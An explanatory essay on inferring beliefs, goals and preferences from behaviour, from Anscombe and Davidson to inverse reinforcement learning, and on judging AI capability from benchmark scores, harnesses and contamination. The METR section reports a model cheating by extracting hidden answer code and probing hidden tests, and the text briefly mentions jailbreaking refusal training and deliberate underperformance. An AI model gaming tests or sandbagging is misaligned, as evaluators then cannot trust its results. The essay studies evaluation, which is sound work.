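The first argument rests on failures. If a pupil does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in other teachers' tests, the tutor suspects that she has memorised his questions. Critics have found similar patterns in language models. A person who understands false beliefs will expect a letter-writer to look for her pen where she left it, even if someone has since moved it without her knowledge. Some models solved standard puzzles of this kind but failed when a researcher made small changes to them. The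 critics conclude that understanding was never the best explanation of the models' successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of reasoning and grant that a catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability. But a single failure may have another cause. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter, so the mistake has more to do with the form of the input than with an inability to count.

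People also make mistakes that look like thoughtless copying. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", though the ark was Noah's. Some models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but these models gave it even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. The comparison with people is fair, but it would be more convincing if we knew how the models respond to correction. Someone who makes the Moses mistake will usually see it when a friend mentions Noah, and will be able to say what else follows from it.

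According to the paper, it is also hard to say what a fair test would be. Changing the names in a puzzle doesn't make it new, but nobody knows how much it must differ from the training text to count as new. It is also unclear how closely a machine's errors must match ours. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but that discomfort may not be a necessary part of believing.

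The second argument appeals to how the models came about or how they work. In one version, a model's training explains its output, so there is no need to posit a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that this has force for consciousness, since a model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. They think the argument works less well for reasoning, because one way to predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to reason. Saying that a model only predicts words therefore does not rule out that it reasons, just as describing the letter-writer's nerve cells does not rule out that she knows French. Saying that a model only predicts words is also uninformative, because it would fit any output.

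In the other version, the models' training history rules out understanding. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the reader's mind, because the training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is hard to establish. A system that has to predict what people write and produce replies they prefer might well learn to represent what they think. Other critics say a mind needs a body, but cognitive scientists still disagree about that.

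These replies work against slogans such as "it's just multiplying matrices", but a critic could offer a more specific explanation. People who understood what they were saying wrote the training text, and their understanding left patterns in it. A model might pick up many of these patterns without acquiring the understanding that produced them. Unlike the slogans, this explanation makes a prediction, which is that the model will go wrong when a problem looks familiar but an important detail has changed, as in the altered riddle.

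This explanation also weakens the paper's starting point. We would have no reason to expect a Martian to talk sensibly to us if it understood nothing. But developers train language models to produce text like ours, which gives us a reason to expect sensible talk from them even if they understand nothing. So fluent conversation is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a Martian. The paper accepts this kind of reasoning for reports of feelings, and it needs to explain why the same reasoning should not apply to understanding.

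Performance can provide some evidence of understanding, because understanding affects how well a system handles new problems. It is much less clear that feeling does. If a system succeeds only by using surface patterns, as some critics argue, it should fail on problems that don't fit those patterns, and investigators can test whether it does. They have to be careful with published examples, however. If a later model solves an altered riddle that critics published, it may have learned to read more closely, or the altered riddle may have been in its training text.

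Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models if we understand these in an undemanding way, but should be much more cautious about consciousness. On one such account, which they take from Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and has the right effects on what the system does. They admit that this account of human belief may be incomplete, but say that a model could even then have a simpler state that deserves to count as mental, which they call "F-belief".

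This is a reasonable way to describe what a model might share with the letter-writer, although people who hear that a chatbot "believes" the boat leaves on Thursday may assume that it will say the same tomorrow. Conversation alone cannot settle whether the chatbot has an F-belief, because that depends partly on what happens inside it, as Block said intelligence does. To find out, investigators would need to look for a state that represents the boat as leaving on Thursday, change it, and see whether the chatbot's advice about when to pack changes too.

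## Why one course of action fits many goals

A chatbot that tells a traveller to pack on Wednesday may well represent the boat as leaving on Thursday, but we could not infer the purpose of the advice from that. Similarly, the letter-writer's line "The boat leaves on Thursday" proves that she was able to write it then, but her will is harder to infer because the line fits many purposes. She may want her sister to catch the boat, or an unwelcome guest to know when he can go home, or she may just be testing a new pen.

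Al-Ghazali thought that a man who picks one of two equal dates shows that he has a will, but we also want to know what people want. The outcome of an action is an unreliable guide to this. A woman who sends her sister a letter wants to reach her even if the letter gets lost. If a thief reads it and learns when her house will be empty, that isn't something she wanted.

### The man at the pump

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known example of this problem in *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house's drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison to kill the leaders of a murderous regime, who live in the house, and has told the man at the pump about it. As the man works, his arm goes up and down, the pump clicks rhythmically and his shadow moves across a rockery. He is also replenishing the water supply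 and poisoning the people inside.

All these descriptions are true of the same pumping, but Anscombe holds that an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, whose single blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but unintentional under the description "striking his father".

Anscombe finds the intentional descriptions by asking the man "Why?" He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he wants to replenish the water supply. A willing assassin would add that he is doing this to poison the people in the house. But if the man is asked why he is beating out a rhythm and says he hadn't noticed, he is not doing that intentionally.

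The man might also say of the poison, "I didn't care about that", and explain that he wanted his pay and was just doing his usual job. Anscombe concludes that he intentionally replenishes the water supply but does not intentionally poison anyone, although he knows the water is poisoned. We may still blame him for the deaths, but we would be wrong to call them his goal.

His answer counts as evidence because he normally knows what he is doing without watching his own arm. It also has consequences that we can check. Anscombe says that nobody can do one thing *in order to* bring about another while accepting that the second won't happen if he does the first. So we could tell the man that the family has moved out and nobody will drink the water. If he was pumping to poison them, he now has no reason to continue, but if he was pumping for his pay, he has as much reason as before. And if he says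 that he was only doing his usual job, we can find out whether pumping is his usual job.

Anscombe recognises that these checks have a limit. One man might not care whether the people die, while another is delighted to learn that his ordinary work will kill them. The two may act and look the same, so an observer may have only their word to go on.

Anscombe thinks we can usually tell what someone is doing intentionally. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out that this does little to explain what intentions are. Anscombe's claim is also much more plausible for some descriptions of an action than for others. Any passer-by can see that the man is pumping, but to know whether he is an assassin they would have to know what he believes about the water.

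### Inferring belief and desire together

The woman's letter to her sister also depends on her beliefs. She probably wants her sister to catch the boat if she believes it leaves on Thursday, and to miss it if she believes it leaves on Wednesday. The watcher could work out what she wants if he knew what she believed, or what she believes if he knew what she wanted, but he can't work out either from the letter alone.

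The American philosopher Donald Davidson built his account of action on such pairs. What he called a "primary reason" for an action is a belief paired with a desire or some other favourable attitude, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. He found a similar circle in language, since we need to know what a speaker believes to work out what her words mean, and what her words mean to work out what she believes. His solution was to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied", as quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*.

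Davidson holds belief steady with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together and are mostly true. If a timetable on the wall gives Thursday, the watcher should assume that the woman has read it correctly, and can then conclude that she wants her sister to catch the boat.

Davidson's model was a method that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, devised in the 1920s for separating beliefs from desires by offering people bets. Suppose the woman would rather have a boat ticket than a train ticket, and does not care who wins a local football match. We offer her two bets:

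- a boat ticket if the home team wins, and a train ticket if it does not;
- a train ticket if the home team wins, and a boat ticket if it does not.

Let *b* and *t* be the values she places on the boat and the train, and *p* the probability she gives to a home win. If she is indifferent between the bets, then *pb* + (1 − *p*)*t* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*b* − *t*) = 0. Since she prefers the boat, *b* − *t* is not zero, so *p* must be one half. We now know how likely she thinks a home win is without knowing how *much* she prefers the boat. We can then use the match to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a coach ticket and either of these bets, she values the coach halfway between the train and the boat.

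The method works only if she weighs values by probabilities, as the equation assumes. Davidson's principle of charity involves a similar assumption about people in general, and *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions how much he can prove by starting from the interpreter's position. An interpreter may have to assume that the woman is rational and well informed in order to begin, but this does not show that she is. If the timetable gives Wednesday and she has misread it, a watcher who assumes that she read it correctly will conclude that she is trying to make her sister miss the boat.

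Davidson could answer that charity applies to everything she says and does, so if she has been begging her sister to visit, the watcher should conclude that she made a mistake. He also thought that a creature whose attitudes made no sense together would have no beliefs or desires. This is plausible for a hopelessly confused creature, but most people are wrong or irrational about only some things, and we can't work out which from the principle.

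### Goals and prediction

Dennett thought we should judge an interpretation by how well it predicts. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. He claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

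The method can be powerful. Dennett imagines Mrs Gardner answering the telephone and telling her husband to buy wine, since he is bringing his boss home for dinner. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate every turn and near collision on the way. Dennett thinks even a Martian who could do this would miss something real, because the husband could have taken many other routes and still arrived with the wine.

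Dennett argues that using the method on an object like a lectern does not help us to predict anything. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose those beliefs and desires to fit.

Anscombe's two men at the pump are a more serious difficulty. One is indifferent to the deaths and the other is delighted, but both pump for their pay, and we may predict their behaviour equally well whichever goal we attribute to them. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person can be equally good and says that there is then no fact about which is correct, but each man presumably knows whether the deaths please him.

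Dennett's argument is stronger if the question is only about their goals. A man who would do nothing in any circumstances to make the poisoning succeed does not have it as a goal, however much he enjoys hearing about it. If he would do something, in some situation he would behave differently from the indifferent man. Dennett also thinks that radically different but equally good interpretations hardly ever arise for anything as complicated as a human being, but work in computer science has since shown that such interpretations are easy to construct.

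### Recovering a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or to each action in a situation. The system then learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward that comes one step later is worth nine-tenths as much.

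Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy the best possible one. If rewards depend only on the situation, the policy is best exactly when each action the agent takes leads, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

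Many reward functions meet this condition. One that gives every situation the same reward always does, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a definite answer, but we cannot tell from the behaviour whether it is correct.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never discovers that function. This is enough for copying a good driver on familiar roads, but it may not be enough for predicting what the driver would do if the roads changed, because drivers who want different things can take the same route until a road closes.

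### Three people who always take tea

These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least makes only random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer without this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and foolishness.

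Take someone who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three combinations of reward function and planner would produce this behaviour.

| Person | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser who likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes whichever drink is worth more | Tea |
| Minimiser who dislikes tea | −1 | 0 | Takes whichever drink is worth less | Tea |
| Person with a fixed routine | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever it is worth | Tea |

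Two agents with different goals can behave identically, so an observer who watched them for years would see no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is very short, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway. They also assume the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

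This matters to anyone who wants to give the person what she likes. Suppose each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. A host who always serves tea might give her a drink worth −1 when she could have had one worth 1, a loss of 2. If he chooses the drink by tossing a coin, his expected loss in the worst case is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some possible reward function.

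### Why the simplest account does not decide

Scientists also find that several theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot use the same preference to conclude that the woman just likes tea. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

They argue that any account of the woman's behaviour already contains a program for that behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But a few more lines turn that shortest program into any of the three kinds of account in the table. If the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the extra lines take 200, each account takes at most 1,000,200 bits, which is close to the minimum.

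With only two drinks to choose from, the maximiser in the table is an ordinary tea-lover. Applied to a whole life, the same method produces a much stranger account. The woman gets a point for every movement she actually makes, so if she trips and spills her tea, she must have wanted to spill it, whereas on the ordinary account she wanted to drink it and was clumsy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary account is more complex than these strange ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

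These considerations show that the ordinary account is complicated, but not that a shorter one could generate the same behaviour. The woman's brain may contain something like separate desires and habits of reasoning, and describing them may be the shortest way to describe what she does. Similarly, the laws of physics are complicated, but they are much shorter than a list of everything that has happened.

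However, this objection does not help with the minimiser. If we take any account of the woman, including the correct one, and reverse both the planner and every value, the result predicts exactly the same behaviour. The reversal might take 20 extra bits. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, as it does on one standard way of preferring simplicity, the original would be favoured by about a million to one. But this advantage depends on the programming language. The minimiser could be shorter than the original in a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number and none for finding the largest, and we can't learn from the woman's behaviour which language to use.

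Dennett's reply about the lectern would exclude some of these accounts. If we have to know what the woman will do before we can write down her routine, the routine does not help us predict it. The reply would not exclude the reversed account, because that account predicts everything the ordinary one does.

### Assumptions about rationality

Nobody seriously thinks that the woman hates tea and always seeks out what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that we could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone, because the observations fit the reversed account equally well.

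Asking her would not help. If she says "I like tea", the minimiser would say it too, since speech is part of behaviour. Answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" are therefore good evidence only if we already assume that people usually try to answer truthfully.

Davidson might say that the minimiser is not a real alternative, because something that makes a person seek tea, pay for it and complain when it runs out is a desire for tea, whatever sign we put in front of the number. This seems right about someone who is reversed in every respect, but it does not settle ordinary cases of irrationality, such as a man who smokes every day and says he wishes he didn't. He may want to smoke and be saying what his doctor would like to hear, or he may want to stop and be too weak to do it, and the two explanations call for different kinds of help.

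The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. This lets an observer recover preferences from imperfect behaviour if the mistakes are random. Suppose a man would enjoy coffee more but orders tea out of habit. If the observer assumes that someone who prefers coffee would order tea by mistake one time in four, the chance of such a person ordering 30 teas in a row is about one in a billion billion. The observer will therefore be almost certain, wrongly, that the man prefers tea.

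Researchers can also assume a particular kind of bias, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and infer the bias and the preferences together. But they have to decide beforehand what counts as a bias. For example, if a man spends his savings on a holiday, they have to decide whether he is overvaluing the present or simply enjoys holidays.

We might learn more by looking at how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could read her mind like a program, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and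 whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But we would first have to know which part of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob, and nothing in Alice's brain is labeled to show this.

### Observation in varied settings

Varied observations help a lot if we can already assume that people choose what they like. There are six ways to rank tea, coffee and water without ties. If the woman chooses tea when all three are available, two rankings remain, and if she chooses coffee when the tea runs out, only one does. We can also swap the cups around to check she isn't just taking the one on the left. But if she is a minimiser, the same choices show that she likes water best and tea least.

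Several results say how far such observations can go. They all make assumptions about the planner and differ in how much of the reward function they recover:

- **Chosen environments:** Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent behaves optimally. By watching it in a small number of well-chosen environments, an observer can recover its reward function except for the scale and the zero point. This is all we could reasonably ask for, because doubling every reward or adding 10 to it makes no difference to what is best.
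- **Two agents or two environments:** Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent chooses better options more often, according to a known formula. If two agents share a reward function but discount the future differently, or act in sufficiently different environments, the observer can recover the rewards except for a constant added to all of them.
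- **A known deadline:** Cao and colleagues also extend a result by Kim and others in which one agent is enough. The rewards must stay the same over time, the observer must know when the task ends and what the ending is worth, and the agent's actions must have sufficiently varied effects. The observer again recovers everything except an added constant.
- **A test for several experts:** *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that researchers can easily check to find out whether the experts they have observed are enough to fix the rewards up to a constant. If the condition fails, they are not.

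In the formula that Cao and colleagues use, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another is proportional to the difference in their values. If someone chooses tea over coffee nine times out of ten and the constant of proportionality is 1, tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than coffee. The formula does not fit a person who *always* chooses tea, because it gives every option some chance of being chosen.

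Observing a single agent usually leaves much more than a constant undetermined in its rewards. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one, so the observer learns only 20 independent numbers, and ten degrees of freedom remain. The rewards are ambiguous because an action can be attractive either for its own sake or for what it leads to.

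Suppose a traveller can stay at home, which is worth 0 to him, or take a boat today and see a friend tomorrow. He counts tomorrow's rewards at nine-tenths of their value and goes 69 per cent of the time. By the formula, going is worth about 0.8 to him. That may be because he enjoys the crossing and doesn't care about the friend, or because he hates the crossing but cares about the friend very much.

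Suppose a second traveller has the same tastes but counts tomorrow's rewards at half, and goes 50 per cent of the time, so going is worth 0 to him. If the crossing is worth *x* and the visit *y*, then *x* + 0.9*y* = 0.8 and *x* + 0.5*y* = 0. The solution is *x* = −1 and *y* = 2, so both men dislike the crossing and go because they want to see the friend.

The calculation depends on the two men having the same tastes, and on the formula being true of them. If they tend to choose whatever is worth less to them, the same figures mean that they love the crossing and dread the friend. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate work out, for each of the standard models of behaviour, exactly how far an agent can depart from the model before an observer draws false conclusions about its rewards. Researchers still need an independent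 reason to think that the agent is within that limit.

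## Judging what an AI system can do from how it performs

A person who decides against a sea voyage may dislike sailing or may be unable to pay the fare. Anyone who infers what he wants from his choice must therefore make an assumption about what he is able to do. Engineers who test AI systems usually reason in the other direction. They set a task, assume that the system's output is directed at completing it, and infer from the result what the system can do.

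### Capacity and performance

The modern distinction between capacity and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In 1965 he separated a speaker's knowledge of a language, which he called "competence", from her use of it on particular occasions. Most English speakers stumble when they hear the sentence "The letter that the woman that the guest annoyed wrote got lost", because they run out of memory. They know the grammar they need, since with a pencil they can work out that the guest annoyed the woman, the woman wrote the letter and the letter got lost.

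Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, extend the distinction to any capability a machine-learning model might have. They imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a language model may fail at a task until the prompt includes a few worked examples, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

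This suggests that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. Reliability matters because a single success, like the beginner's bullseye, may be luck.

Harding and Sharadin argue that reliability is not enough. Kevin may have memorised which vases in the collection are forgeries, or he may be picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forged ones. BERT, an early language model, did something similar when researchers tested whether it could tell if a conclusion followed from premises. It scored well largely because it followed simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. By that rule, "The guest wrote to the woman" follows from "The woman wrote to the guest". BERT did much worse on examples that researchers built to make these rules give the wrong answer.

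Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow an idea from philosophers who analyse human ability, that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. On their account, a model can add if, under some conditions, it reliably gives the right sum whenever its output is best explained as directed at adding. They say that a model whose output is best explained this way is "trying" to add, but they do not claim that it intends anything.

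They also propose a test of whether a system is trying to do a task. If a chatbot answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34, the tester can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then replace "plus" with "the sum of", which should not. If an earlier instruction told the chatbot to print 57 whatever the question, it will still print 57 when the numbers change, which shows that it got the first answer right without adding.

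The test cannot separate two capacities that always produce the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and say that investigators may then have to look inside the model. Their account also means that we can't judge what a system can do without some view of what its output is directed at. Forming that view is fairly easy with addition, because we can change the numbers to check whether the system is just printing 57 every time. It is much harder with long and complicated tasks.

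### Why a failure usually shows less than a success

A tester can show that a model is able to do something by finding only one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Showing that it can't is harder, because she would have to rule out every other prompt, tool and setting, and in practice she can try only a few.

A model may fail because the prompt was unclear or because it lacked a tool, such as a calculator. It may also refuse. Developers train chatbots not to produce hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin think this training usually makes a model less likely to try without removing its ability, since users can often get round the training with an unusual prompt. A system might also do badly on purpose, if a low score served one of its goals.

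Suppose a system that can repair a certain kind of bug succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it tries, but an unclear prompt or a refusal stops it from trying half the time. It then succeeds in 47.5 per cent of all tests. A system that can't repair such bugs might succeed by luck once in a thousand tests. A success is then 475 times as likely from the capable system, but a failure is only about 1.9 times as likely from the incapable one. Repeating the test will not help much unless the tester changes the conditions, because the same unclear prompt can stop the system every time.

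Success is much weaker evidence that a system is capable if an incapable system may have seen the answer. If an incapable system has a 40 per cent chance of already knowing the repair, one success multiplies the odds that the system is capable by only about 1.2.

### Problems that models had already seen

Many software projects keep public records of their bugs and the changes that fixed them. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that uses 500 of these bugs. For each one, the model gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to pass tests the model has not seen.

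AI companies routinely reported their scores on this benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped. OpenAI had used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about what they remembered. For some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini recalled one fix when given only the problem's identification number.

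GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it added the setting because it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Solving a harder problem is normally better evidence of skill, but here the difficulty makes it more likely that the model was relying on memory.

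An engineer who remembered the same release notes would seem experienced, and it is not obvious that the model did anything wrong. But such memory helps only with bugs that someone has already fixed. It is like a version of Block's table of stored answers that is small enough to build. Recalling a fix is little evidence of whether the model could repair a bug that a customer reported this morning.

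### Faulty tests

OpenAI also checked the tests by having at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for things the description had not mentioned. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

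A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the top model may have had very little room to improve, even though it had failed almost a fifth of the problems.

OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so this audit was much better at finding tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI found both kinds when it examined SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per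 cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

For 9.4 per cent of the problems, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1 per cent of the problems.

The top-scoring model passed 80.3 per cent of the problems, or 587 of 731. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even on the agents' lower count, it passed at least 56. We can't tell from the score alone whether it repaired each of these properly and happened to satisfy an arbitrary test, repaired it only in part, or remembered the answer.

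### One model in two harnesses

Even when the problems are sound, it may be unclear whether a score measures the capacity of the model or of the software around it. A language model does not by itself keep information from one request to the next. Testers therefore run it inside a harness, software that supplies the model with information and carries out the actions it selects. In a long game, the model depends on the harness for a record of what has happened so far.

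ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It gives the model's best result as 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

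In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and condensed the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran the model at six settings, which control how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
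| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra even did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in its notes when it had no other place for it.

OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has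 an interest in higher scores, but memory also made a large difference in ARC Prize's own results for Astra.

Harding and Sharadin would probably treat the 99.9 per cent as the better measure of what Astra can do. They think we should compare models under the conditions that suit each one best, provided that those conditions do not supply the answer. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's reasoning between moves without giving it any hints about the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly.

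ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because the harness treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement, but it means the lower score measures Astra's note-taking together with its play.

Other harnesses contribute more. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs, and it built one to solve mazes in a game and another to predict how the guards moved. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the people ARC Prize tested had no such tools. A program that searches a maze does some of the work that we would otherwise attribute to the player. Harding and Sharadin suggest that once the software around a model becomes this elaborate, we should treat the whole as a new model.

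Whichever harness we prefer, we have to use the same one when we compare models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra still did far better than Sol on that harness, but much of the larger gap came from the change of harness.

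### How GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses their ability as a length of time. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the time horizon with how long the system can run.

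To find a system's time horizon, METR gives the system software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its results. If a system completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take people one hour, 50 per cent of those that take four hours and 20 per cent of those that take sixteen, its time horizon is four hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not find a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR's estimate for Sol depended on how it treated these attempts.

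| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The same results can give different success rates depending on how cheating is counted. A system that makes ten attempts at long tasks might succeed honestly in two, fail honestly in four and cheat in four. Its success rate is then 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 33 per cent if we discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success.

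METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for a client who wants to know how often the system will finish a job by permitted means. But this may understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the problem properly. Someone worried about what Sol could achieve by any means might prefer to count cheating as success. Cheating does show an ability, though perhaps to find weaknesses in tests rather than to write software.

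Harding and Sharadin hold that we should ignore outputs that are not directed at the task, so discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated comes closest to their account. They also warn against drawing conclusions when few attempts remain. Without the discarded attempts, METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of its interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The tasks on which Sol cheated may also have been the hardest for it.

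METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

More tests of the same kind would not settle which figure is right, because that depends on how people meant the task to be done. A programmer who finds the solution in existing source code is often doing her job well, but Sol was cheating when it did this because METR had meant it to work out the answer for itself. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of what testers count as cheating may come from a different reading of the task.

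Al-Ghazali's observer wanted to infer power from a finished piece of work. To do the same with an AI system, an observer must first decide what counts as doing the work. This decision need not be arbitrary. We say that a pupil who copied her answers has not shown she can do long division, because we want her to be able to do sums that nobody has done for her. But what counts depends on our purposes, so a tester should state the rule along with the score.

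There is also a statistical reason for caution. METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption, reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 systems, and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

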